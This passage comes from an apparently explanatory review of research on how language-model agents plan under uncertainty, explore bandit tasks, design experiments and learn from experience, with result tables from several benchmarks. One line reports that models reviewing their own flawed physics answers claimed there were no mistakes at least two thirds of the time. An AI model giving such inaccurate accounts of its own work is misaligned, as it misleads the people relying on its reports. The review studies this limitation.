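| Minesweeper, 4 × 4 | 67 | 83 | 67 |
| Minesweeper, 6 × 6 | 13 | 63 | 0 |

Qwen did no better in Lava when it could see all the lava (middle column), so hidden facts can't be the main problem there. It may have misread the grid or lost track of which way it was facing. The same applies to the four rooms and the locked door. The blocks give much better evidence that hidden facts matter, because Qwen's win rate fell from 97% to 50% when it could see only one column and did not know which column that was. In Minesweeper, the full view shows where the mines are, which removes the puzzle.

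Pinductor's advantage on the grids is large, but it comes from the whole system. A single set of programs from the model, without revision or practice, won only 8% of Lava runs. Calculated beliefs can also be wrong if the rules behind them are wrong. In the blocks world, none of the recorded runs showed what happens when the gripper is pushed against the end of the row. In 11 of the 30 test runs, the model's program wrongly moved the gripper around to the other end, and Pinductor won none of those runs. Pinductor won 95% of the runs in which the program was exactly right.

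*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, by Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, describes an agent that extracts short facts after each run. In later runs, it uses them to predict the results of possible moves several steps ahead. The agent earned more total reward than simpler agents on versions of FrozenLake, a game in which the player must cross ice without falling into a hole. The gain may come as much from experience of earlier games as from looking ahead.

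### Outcomes that no observation could reveal

Even a planner that observes everything can face uncertainty, because an action may fail. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) begins with a choice between two investments. One always pays 0.9, and the other pays 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing, which averages 0.6. RAP, an earlier planning method built on language models, samples several predictions of an action's outcome from the model and keeps only the most frequent one. It therefore treats the risky investment as a certain 1 and chooses it. Prompting a model to consider uncertainty did not fix the problem. PlanU's method records a range of possible returns for each action and correctly chooses the safe investment.

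They also tested three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on Blocks World problems in which each action had a 20% chance of doing nothing. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a calculated column for comparison:

| Actions needed | Step-by-step reasoning | PlanU | Perfect fixed plan, no retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 100% | 64% |
| 4 | 24% | 84% | 41% |
| 6 | 12% | 52% | 26% |
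| 8 | 1% | 24% | 17% |

The last column is 0.8 multiplied by itself once for each action. If the model wrote a fixed list of actions and never repeated a failed one, even a flawless list would have succeeded only 64% of the time on the easiest problems. Much of the unaided model's apparent weakness could therefore come from bad luck that it had no chance to correct. PlanU beats this ceiling by trying actions in the environment itself during its search and observing the results. This works in a simulator that can be reset, but not when the agent has only one chance.

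A travel-planning test by Deng and colleagues was closer to everyday contingency planning. It included random flight and train delays that could ruin the rest of an itinerary. Across 45 trips, itineraries made with step-by-step reasoning met an average of 2% of the constraints, and those made with PlanU met 22%. These scores do not show whether any itinerary included a fallback for a missed connection.

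### Giving the model calculated probabilities

Chattopadhayay and Halder's tiger game directly tests whether a model acts sensibly on a belief. As described earlier, GPT-4o won more games with calculated probabilities, but describing its own beliefs in words made no difference. The scoring program recorded those verbal beliefs as exactly 50–50, although the correct probability after one reading is 85%. But the program entered 50–50 whenever it could not extract usable numbers, so GPT-4o may have had a view it did not express numerically.

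The calculated probabilities influenced what GPT-4o did. In one variant, the program always displayed 50–50, regardless of the readings, and GPT-4o kept listening until time ran out in 23 of 25 games.

GPT-4o still stopped listening too early in the normal version. When the readings for one door outnumber those for the other by two, opening a door earns about 6.7 points on average. Waiting for a lead of three raises this to 9.4, while the extra listening subtracts only about 1.6 points. A player following that rule would listen about 3.2 more times after the first reading. GPT-4o averaged 1.45, closer to the 1.7 that a lead of two requires. Accurate probabilities helped it a great deal, but it did not fully account for the value of another reading.

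In the second task, GPT-4o attacked a simulated network of six machines. Each machine was either vulnerable or secure, and scans sometimes gave the wrong result. The average score was −5.4 when GPT-4o saw only the latest observation, −2.8 with calculated probabilities and 7.9 with beliefs in words. Each average had a margin of error of more than ten points either way, so the ranking is weak evidence about which method works best, and it doesn't support the idea that calculated probabilities always help.

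### Plans with branches written in advance

In a direct test, a frontier model writes a complete contingent plan and a program checks every branch. Such tests appear to be rare, and none of the experiments above is one. Conventional contingent planners have existed for decades and could serve as a baseline, but they need a complete, handwritten description of the world. Huang and colleagues note that few systems combine such planners with descriptions written by language models.

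Current models should not have serious trouble with the format, since Corrêa and colleagues found that the best ones solve about as many planning problems as the strongest conventional planners when every fact is known. A problem with three hidden yes-or-no facts has only eight possible starting states, so a checker could run the plan from each, and a failure would be hard to attribute to length.

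The wording of the prompt matters more. Requiring a branch for every possibility tests whether a model can write a contingent plan, but not whether it would think of writing one, because the model has already been told that things may go wrong. To test that, the prompt should allow branches without mentioning the hidden facts, and a simple list of actions should be the better plan for some of the problems.

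## Whether models seek out the information they lack

A branch in a plan is useful only if the agent finds out which branch to take. In the bridge example, an agent can fail to look at all, check a bridge that isn't on its route, or see that a bridge is closed but not revise its belief, and so set off for it anyway. Each mistake can end in the same failed journey, so a good test records what the agent looked at and what it concluded, as well as whether it arrived.

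### How bad luck can hide the better option

Suppose a player has two buttons that pay either 1 or nothing. Button A pays 60% of the time and button B 40%, but the player doesn't know this. Researchers call this kind of problem a bandit, after the slot machine, and they usually measure performance by regret, which is how much less the player's choices earn on average than the best button would have earned:

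regret = (m − m₁) + (m − m₂) + (m − m₃) + …

The formula has one term per round. m is the average reward of the best button, m₁ is the average reward of the button the player presses in round 1, and so on. Pressing A adds nothing to regret, and pressing B adds 0.2 even if B happens to give a reward, so regret mostly doesn't depend on luck.

Here is how a game might go for a greedy player, who follows the simple rule mentioned earlier (try each button once, then press whichever has the better average):

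| Round | Button | Reward | Average of A | Average of B | Regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.6 |

B's average can keep falling but never reach 0, because B has paid once, so the player never presses A again. After 100 rounds the regret is 19.8, about a third of what A would have earned. This start happens 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Playing for longer doesn't help, because the player only gets new evidence about B.

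The standard remedy is to add a bonus for uncertainty. A rule called UCB ("upper confidence bound") adds √(2 ln t ÷ n) to each button's average, where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. After the four rounds above, A scores 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 and B scores 0.33 + 0.96 = 1.29, so the rule selects A again in round 5.

### GPT-4 and the five buttons

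In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on the five-button problem described earlier. They varied the prompt in five ways: whether the choices were buttons or advertisements, whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, whether the model saw every past result or only the averages, whether it named one choice or gave a probability for each, and whether it reasoned in words first.

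In 5 of 10 runs with the plainest prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of a 100-round game. The greedy rule fails this way 48% of the time and UCB 2%. The only prompt that worked combined the hint, the averages and a repeated instruction to reason in words, and was run with the randomness in GPT-4's output turned off. With two other prompts, GPT-4 didn't abandon the best button, but only because it kept pressing all five about equally often, so it barely used what it had found out.

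Judging the prompts by reward alone would have favored the wrong one. The median run scored 0.63 with the plainest prompt and 0.47 with the successful one, on a scale where 1 means always pressing the best button and 0 means never pressing it. A greedy player that finds the best button early does very well, and a median over ten short runs can hide the runs that never find it.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider the averages important because software can't always summarise a more complicated history so neatly. But the difference in their larger comparison, with 40 runs of 200 rounds each, was so small that it could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 abandoned the best button in about five runs when it saw the raw history and in one when it saw the averages.

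### Reasoning helps, and names get in the way

Reasoning models do better on simple bandits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek the same games that people had played in earlier experiments. In ten-round games with two options, models that reasoned before choosing explored about as much as people did, including directed exploration, which means choosing an option because little is known about it. In a 300-round game with four options whose payoffs drifted, people adapted better than the models and had the lowest regret. Because payoffs change in that game, players have to keep rechecking options that used to be poor.

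An option's name can also stop a model from exploring. In August 2026, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, tested three models on bandits whose options paid 75, 50 and 25. In the runs below the payoffs had no noise, so pressing each option once was enough to find the best. The options had either random strings for names or the names "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", which were sometimes swapped so that "Highest" paid least. The table shows regret as a share of the maximum possible:

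| Player | Random strings | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB (ignores names) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Starting with an option called "Highest" is reasonable, and a player who gets 25 from it can't tell that 25 is low. But the models could have found out by trying the other two options. They also explored much more when all the payoffs were negative, although the differences between the options were the same. If a model were responding to the value of information, the sign of the payoffs would not affect how much it explored. These results fit the retrieval view fairly well, at least for these models, none of which was among the strongest available.

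### Trying something new or checking again

The strongest models also misjudge where to look. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) built a simulated laboratory in which an agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters. Only 7% work at all, and these tend to be one letter away from others that work. Each measurement is slightly noisy, so a high reading may be luck. The agent can measure a new candidate or remeasure an old one, and at the end it names its choice.

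The table covers an artificial set of candidates and one based on GB1, a real protein, with the names scrambled. The best candidate in each set has a value of 8.76. The simple rule in the last row repeats the current best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries untested candidates that differ from it by one letter.

| Agent | Repeats, artificial | Final choice, artificial | Repeats, GB1 | Final choice, GB1 |
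|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Karim and Keon chose the rule's number of repeats after seeing which number worked best. Still, Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 used half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats even when every reading was exact, so that repeating it added no information. On GB1, DeepSeek tested only 2.4 different candidates per run on average.

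The models seem to have kept rechecking candidates because they could not come up with new ones to try. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats in all three models and greatly improved two models' choices on the protein data. A running summary of the readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, although a similar summary was part of the one prompt that worked for GPT-4 in 2024. A description of how the candidates' values were built made just as little difference.

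Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It explored about as well as the simple rule but often chose a candidate it had measured only once. For a candidate worth 7.7, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.56, which is larger than the differences between most of the final choices in the table. Karim and Keon replaced its last round of measurements with repeats of its leading candidates, but this recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing wrongly.

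*Failing to Explore* (2026) describes similar behavior in a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When the model searched for the highest point of a hidden landscape, it often settled on a minor peak early and used most of its remaining tries nearby.

### Choosing evidence and using it

A poor final answer can come from poor evidence or from a poor reading of good evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately with a game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then says which is the 90% button, and only that last answer counts.

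At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being special. If the player presses A and sees red, the probability that A is special rises to (0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 37.5%. If the player sees green, it falls to 6.25%. With these numbers, the best strategy is always to press the available button that is most likely to be special, and a perfect player is right 67.8% of the time.

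Guiomar and colleagues then calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have been right using only the evidence each player had collected. If the perfect reasoner scores below 67.8%, the player chose poor evidence. If the player scores below the perfect reasoner, the player misread the evidence.

Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from misreading evidence by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from choosing poor evidence by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at reading the evidence, but every model was worse at choosing it, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one. People were right about 61% of the time overall, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini, so total scores alone would not show that people chose better evidence.

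### Finding a rule by experiment

In a bandit task, the player chooses from a short list of options, but an agent trying to discover a rule has to invent its own tests, and it's easy to invent tests that only confirm what it already believes. Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960 by asking people to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Someone who suspects that each number goes up by two might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" both times. The rule was only that the numbers increase, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown that the first idea was too narrow.

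*Numberwang*, a pilot experiment from around the end of 2024, gave 11 models a harder version with ten rules, such as "the list must contain an odd number of odd numbers". Each model saw three lists that fitted the rule and could then test five lists of its own per round for up to 19 rounds. The models found 11% of the rules on average. Four models found none, five found one, o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four.

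The prompt told the models to try to prove themselves wrong, but they didn't do so consistently. Some also added special cases to a failing idea instead of dropping it. The models seem to have failed both to choose useful tests and to revise their beliefs, but they also made other kinds of errors. In about a quarter of cases, the software couldn't read the model's answer because of its format, and the smaller models made arithmetic mistakes. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the top scorer, also checked the lists and judged the final answers, including its own. With only one attempt at each of ten rules, the difference between a score of four and a score of three means very little. The experimenters planned a follow-up with randomly generated worlds, partly because models may have seen some of these rules in training.

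Newer models did much better at a similar game based on Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s in which players work out a secret rule about which cards they may lay down. In this single-player version, the model gets 12 cards and learns after each play whether the rule allows that card. Scores start from a theoretical maximum of 30, and the model loses one point per turn and two per wrong guess at the rule. Fourteen models from around the start of 2026 played 78 rounds each, covering 26 rules such as "only red cards" and "alternate between odd and even ranks".

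GPT-5.2 Pro eventually found the rule in 97% of its rounds but came only fifth. It kept playing for an average of 4.6 turns after it had the right rule. A player loses one point for each extra turn and two for a wrong guess, so it should guess once it is at least two thirds sure. Most of the other models guessed too often instead. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 17.3 points.

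GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore good at discovering rules but bad at deciding when to stop looking. Nobody analysed whether the models chose cards that could have disproved their guesses, and a hand of 12 cards limits that choice anyway. Nobody compared the models with humans either.

*PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) turns 97 physics problems into simulations. The model sets the inputs, sees the output, and has up to 100 experiments to find the equation that connects them. At the easiest of four levels, the model also gets a full description of the physical situation, while at the hardest it gets no description and the variables have names like "var_1".

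| Model | Solved, full description | Solved, no description | Experiments, full description | Experiments, no description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 31% | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| o4-mini | 63% | 28% | 7.2 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23% | 12% | 7.5 | 10.9 |

Gemini and o4-mini ran more experiments when they knew less, as a sensible investigator would. But even without a description, they used only about a fifth of their budget. These counts cover only the problems they solved, so they don't show whether the models gave up too early on the rest.

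Chen and colleagues conclude that current models can't design effective experiments for complicated problems, since no model solved a problem with ten or more variables without the full description. This doesn't quite follow, because working out a long equation from numbers is hard even with excellent data. Giving the models results from well-chosen experiments would show how much of the difficulty lies in choosing the experiments.

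### When the evidence contradicts what the model knows

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) gives the model 10 to 12 everyday observations from a world with different physics, so the model doesn't have to choose experiments. It must then state the rules, make them precise, predict new cases and review its own work. Each task takes place in a fresh session, which carries over only the model's earlier written answers. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts in each of three worlds.

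In the first world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so a block moves at full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops as soon as they let go. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts. Gemini read these observations but still reverted to ordinary physics in four of its five attempts. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts but failed three because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. If graded only on the physics, the models would have passed 9 of 15 attempts.

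The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster. The pass rate was again 6 of 15. Some failures occurred because the test banned modern terms even when a model mentioned a modern idea only to reject it.

In the third world, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. No attempt passed. None of the 60 numerical predictions had the wrong direction, but 23 had the wrong amount, usually because the model had gone back to standard physics for part of the calculation. For example, a spring's swing of 10 cm should shrink to about 3.7 cm in 100 seconds. A model that instead assumes the spring's energy shrinks by 1% per second, and calculates the swing from that, gets about 6 cm.

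The models' reviews of their own work rarely helped. In every world, when an attempt contained a mistake, the model reported that there was none at least two thirds of the time.

### Checking how the world works before acting

An agent may also need to find out what its own actions do. Fang and Ke built InfoSeeker for situations like their robot arm, whose controls are slightly off. It first prompts the model to look for gaps in its knowledge and run small tests, such as sending the arm to a few positions and seeing where it ends up. It then summarises the results and plans the task. They compared it with four other planning methods, using two models that were not reasoning models. These are the percentages of tasks completed when something was hidden or had changed:

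| Task | Gemini 2.0 Flash, best other method | Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker | GPT-4o, best other method | GPT-4o, InfoSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with shifted controls | 6 | 80 | 12 | 22 |
| Moving robot with reversed controls | 18 | 46 | 8 | 44 |
| Mixing paint from mislabelled tubes | 6 | 14 | 10 | 36 |
| Building one stack, unknown block in hand | 22 | 62 | 20 | 34 |
| Building several stacks, unknown block in hand | 36 | 34 | 50 | 26 |

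Fang and Ke's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from one model on one task. GPT-4o gained 10 points on the same task, and when there were several stacks, it did much worse with their method than with another.

The most useful comparison is a control on the single-stack task, in which the other methods got the same warning about uncertainty as InfoSeeker. The best of them still completed only 28% of the tasks, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. The warning hardly helped unless the prompt also made the model check whether something was wrong. This suggests these models could often use the information but didn't look for it unprompted. Not looking wasn't the only problem, however. With the reversed controls, one of the other methods kept ordering the robot forward and right even though the robot moved backward and left every time.

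In *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested small models on household tasks and text games with unstated rules, such as that the agent can't hold two objects at once. A model that breaks a rule may be told only that "nothing happened", and it often tries the same thing again. The researchers trained a second small model to read the record every six steps, work out which rule might explain the failures and suggest a new plan. This raised average scores by 14 to 19 points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main model already had the evidence in its context, so in these cases the second model helped mostly by interpreting it.

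### Asking for a missing fact

Sometimes an agent can get a fact most quickly by asking the person who set the task. Fang and Ke report a promising example from TravelPlanner, a test in which agents plan trips from a user's request. The InfoSeeker method tried to find out whether "Washington" meant the state or the capital, while the other methods missed the ambiguity. However, one example doesn't show how often InfoSeeker notices such gaps, and it produced an acceptable plan for only 6.1% of requests, compared with 5.6% for the best alternatives.

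A test of whether models ask only for the information they need could leave a necessary fact out of some requests and an irrelevant one out of others, with a small penalty for each question. If a user requests a flight to Washington without saying whether they mean the state or D.C., the agent should ask before booking. If they haven't said whether they want a window seat and every seat costs the same, it can book the flight and let them choose later.

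## Whether performance improves because of experience

An agent that has found something out should do better the next time that knowledge matters. But results can also change because later problems are easier or harder, as Claude's uneven progress through Pokémon Red showed.

### Gain

Testers can get around this with the baseline mentioned earlier, the same system without its experience. In a stateful run, the system keeps its experience from one problem to the next. In a stateless run on the same problems, the harness erases everything after each one. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, define the gain on each problem as the difference in reward:

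gain = stateful reward − stateless reward

Whatever makes a problem hard affects both rewards, so the difference shows what the experience was worth.

Suppose an agent has to answer four questions about an unfamiliar database and can run up to 15 queries for each. A correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the queries used, so an answer that took three queries earns 0.8. In this made-up example, the questions get harder:

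| Question | Queries, stateless | Queries, stateful | Reward, stateless | Reward, stateful | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 7.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The stateful score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 although the agent is learning. If the questions came in the opposite order, the stateless score would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 although the agent had learned nothing.

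Tasks have different kinds of reward, such as money won at poker or the accuracy of a forecast. To average over them, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average stateful reward − average stateless reward) ÷ (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

In the example, this ratio is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, so experience produced 40% of the possible gain. Physics teachers have long used the same ratio to compare courses whose students start at different levels.

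A system can also have a high gain because it performs very poorly without its memory. On one of the benchmark's tasks, estimating patients' survival, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest gain of 12 systems and the lowest score. Evaluations should therefore report the plain score alongside the gain.

### Learning from rewards, errors and examples

In Song and colleagues' Game of 24 experiment, described earlier, a model used scores to improve its answer to a single problem. Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, had already tested whether rewards also help with new problems. In one of their tasks, a model sorted customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories. After each guess, it learned only whether the guess was right, then got a different message. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a separate set of test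 messages rose from 6.2% to 72.2%.

When the researchers removed or inverted the rewards, the improvement almost disappeared. This control is more specific than a stateless run because it keeps the history and removes only the information about what worked.

However, the models learned mainly from their successes. The simplest method, which kept every past guess in the context, didn't work until the harness removed the wrong guesses. The model was then building its own list of correct examples, which is useful but isn't learning from mistakes.

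An error in the context can even lead a small model to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models, after seeing one of their tool calls fail, repeated the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect remained when a neutral response replaced the error message, so the models seem to have been copying text in their context.

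Good examples don't always help either. In *LMAct*, Ruoss, Pardo and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, up to 512 complete expert demonstrations of tasks such as chess, crosswords and an Atari game. The models saw no rewards and no explanation of the rules. More demonstrations steadily improved performance in a few cases, but mostly made little difference. Nearly all the models could replay a single demonstration from their context when the starting position was the same, so they could read the examples, but they had trouble applying them to a new position.

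Feedback in words had limited effects on somewhat newer models. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 made only modest use of a teacher's comments over several attempts at hard reasoning problems. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents work through series of five professional assignments and must pass each one to unlock the next. Detailed feedback and a second submission raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. A second submission would help a little even without feedback, so the feedback itself probably added less than that. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of assignments.

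### Six tasks with something to learn

Continual Learning Bench, published in June 2026, measures gain directly. (CL-bench, by Dou and colleagues, is a different benchmark that mostly tests whether models can apply knowledge stated in the context.) Continual Learning Bench has six tasks, each a series of problems that share a hidden structure. The structure has to be specific to the task, so that a model can't have learned it in training, and the early problems have to contain clues that help with later ones. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task.

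| Task | Problems | What a system could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including those that are silent at the moment |
| Fixing bugs | 19 issues | How two software projects organise and test their code |
| Estimating patients' survival | 20 studies | Which factors matter for a fictional disease |
| Answering questions about a database | 40 questions | Where the data is and what units it uses |
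| Playing poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | How fast sales grow for each type of product and city |

Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times on every task, except for one system that they could afford to run only once on most tasks. They shuffled the problems between runs where the design allowed it. These are the normalised gains in percent, averaged over the six tasks:

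| How the system keeps its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 25.4 | 20.1 | 6.2 |
| Notepad that the model updates | 18.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Coding agent that shortens long histories (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9 | 14.6 | – |
| Mem0, which stores facts and retrieves the most relevant | – | 20.2 | – |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | – | 8.6 | – |

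Claude Opus 4.7 reached 19.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 16.4% with their full histories. So the best system achieved about a quarter of the available gain, and a more capable model from the same company achieved less.

It is safer to say that memory systems had no consistent advantage over plain histories than to conclude, as Asawa and colleagues do, that plain histories outperform them. Mem0 tied with the full history on GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad. The margins of error are mostly between 3 and 6 points, and 9 points for GPT-5.4 with its full history. They are also too narrow, because each system had only one stateless run per task, and luck in that run shifts the gain of all five stateful runs. In late November 2026, the online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, still listed only these 12 systems, with slightly different averages. Claude Code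 was now level with the full history on Sonnet 4.6, at 24.1%, and Mem0 was ahead of the full history on GPT-5.4, 22.4% to 18.9%. ACE cost more than three times as much to run as the same model with its full history.

Results differed widely between tasks, which the average doesn't show. In the radio task, all 12 systems had nearly the same stateless score, about 0.22 out of 1 per scan, presumably because a system without memory can only report the transmitters it sees. With its full history, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.51, and the whole difference came from remembering. In the survival task, hardly any system learned anything. The agents got no score after each study, so they had to identify for themselves which patterns held from one study to the next.

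In poker, five of the 12 systems did worse with experience than without. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the game's standard betting unit) over 120 hands when it started each hand fresh, but only 115 when it kept a notepad.

Experience can mislead an agent, as it did in the sales task. An agent that had scored 0.945 decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. Its score fell to 0.936. It then decided it had predicted too few, and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Growth rates in this task are constant, so the agent should have combined the evidence from all the years it had seen instead of reacting to the last one.

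### A database that changes halfway

The database contains Amazon product reviews, with abbreviated names and inconsistent conventions. Prices, for example, are in cents for electronics and in dollars for office products and musical instruments. One question is how many verified purchases there are in the electronics data. An agent that has learned that electronics is group "g2" and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases needs only one query. A fresh agent first needs two or three queries to find this out.

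After question 20, the benchmark changes the database, and the agent has to notice:

- The electronics table gets a new column with updated prices, but the old column stays.
- Office products get a new column for verified purchases, which is filled in for only 70% of reviews.
- The dates of reviews of musical instruments move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old dates disappear.
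- A new table of product attributes replaces the old one for musical instruments, which remains under another name with some rows missing.

The price change is especially hard to notice because an agent that looks up a price in the old column still gets a normal result. Its only sign that its knowledge is out of date is the feedback that its answer was wrong. Asawa and colleagues report that the systems often stuck to early beliefs despite such feedback.

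On this task, condensing or selecting experience did not always work better than keeping the full history. Two systems that do this did better than the full history with the same model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 captured 44% of the available gain, compared with 25% for the full history, and Mem0 with GPT-5.4 captured 36%, compared with 24%. A full history contains the old facts and the new ones side by side, and the model has to work out which still apply. But the other systems of this kind did worse than the full history. With GPT-5.4, the notepad captured 19%, Codex 17% (in a single run) and ACE 7%. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad captured 11%.

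### Keeping old lessons and absorbing new ones

A system can fail here by forgetting what is still true or by not taking in what has changed. Asawa and colleagues therefore split the normalised gain into two parts, which they call stability and plasticity. Each task has phases, such as the database before and after the migration. Stability comes from the first problem of each phase, when the system has only its older experience to go on. Plasticity comes from all the other problems, where it has also had feedback from the current phase. Each part is

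(share of problems in this group) × (their average gain) ÷ (maximum reward − average stateless reward)

and the two add up to the normalised gain.

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability, while full histories and Claude Code had the most plasticity. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from feedback within the current phase.

This distinction is sensible, but the database task measures it weakly. Only question 21 can contribute to stability, since the agent has nothing to remember at question 1. If the agent does badly on question 21, it may have forgotten the old facts, or it may have remembered them and applied one that was no longer true. The poker task is better designed to measure retention, because two of the opponents come back after the agent has played against someone else. An agent that remembers them should play well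 immediately, without having to relearn their habits.

### When a stated rule stops being true

Statements in the prompt can also compete with experience. Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt (2026), in *Prompt carefully! ChatGPT displays rule-based insensitivity to contingencies*, had models play 80 rounds of rock–paper–scissors, choosing Sam or Alex as their opponent in each round. For the first 40 rounds, choosing the weaker player (Sam, for instance) gave a 70% chance of winning, 15% of tying and 15% of losing. Then the two players swapped roles. In half of the conditions, the prompt included a sentence such as "Sam is not very good at this game", which was accurate until the swap.

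Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt tested GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026. With the sentence in the prompt, all four responded to the change more slowly, but to very different degrees. According to the journal's summary, GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly adapted, while Claude Opus 4.5 remained flexible. Turning on extended reasoning made little difference overall.

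Staying with Sam for 40 rounds is far too cautious. Suppose the swap reverses the player's odds, so that the player has a 70% chance of losing to the stronger opponent. Each loss to Sam is then 4.7 times as likely after the swap as before it. A sensible player who initially saw only a 1% chance of a swap would raise that to about 50% after three losses in a row, and to about 83% after four.

However, the model could have noticed the losses and still trusted the prompt, which described Sam's skill as a fact. Asking it each round how likely it was to beat each player would help distinguish this from a failure to learn. The practical risk is the same either way, because users often put facts in a prompt that later go out of date.

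### Newer models and outdated notes

Models have improved a great deal on at least one test of this kind. In November 2026, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, published ReScopeBench, which has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as a cinema booking system and a course registration office. They ran 20 models with and without experience from earlier tasks, all in the same harness. Agents had limited budgets, so one that had to rediscover everything would usually run out. The last column here follows from the other two:

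| Model | Score without experience | Score with experience | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 75% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 68% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.6 | 66.2 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 15% |

These gains are much higher than the 25% on Continual Learning Bench, but the tests differ. ReScopeBench mostly requires recalling facts and rules that an agent can write down once and look up later, which is easier than inferring a growth rate from noisy sales. Yet GPT-5.4, the only model in both tests, did no better on ReScopeBench, so the newer models' high gains are unlikely to come only from an easier test. GPT-5.4 struggled partly because it rarely consulted its records, doing so 0.14 times per task compared with 6.4 for GPT-5.5. Each model went through each series only once, but that matters little for gaps this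 large.

The applications also change without warning. A delivery folder may move while the rules for deliveries stay the same. A good agent corrects the location in its notes and leaves the rules alone. Huang and colleagues followed 487 cases in which an agent's notes had been right before such a change. The notes contained only 21% of the new information after the first task that the change affected, and 65% by the fourth. Throughout, the notes kept about 90% of what was still true.

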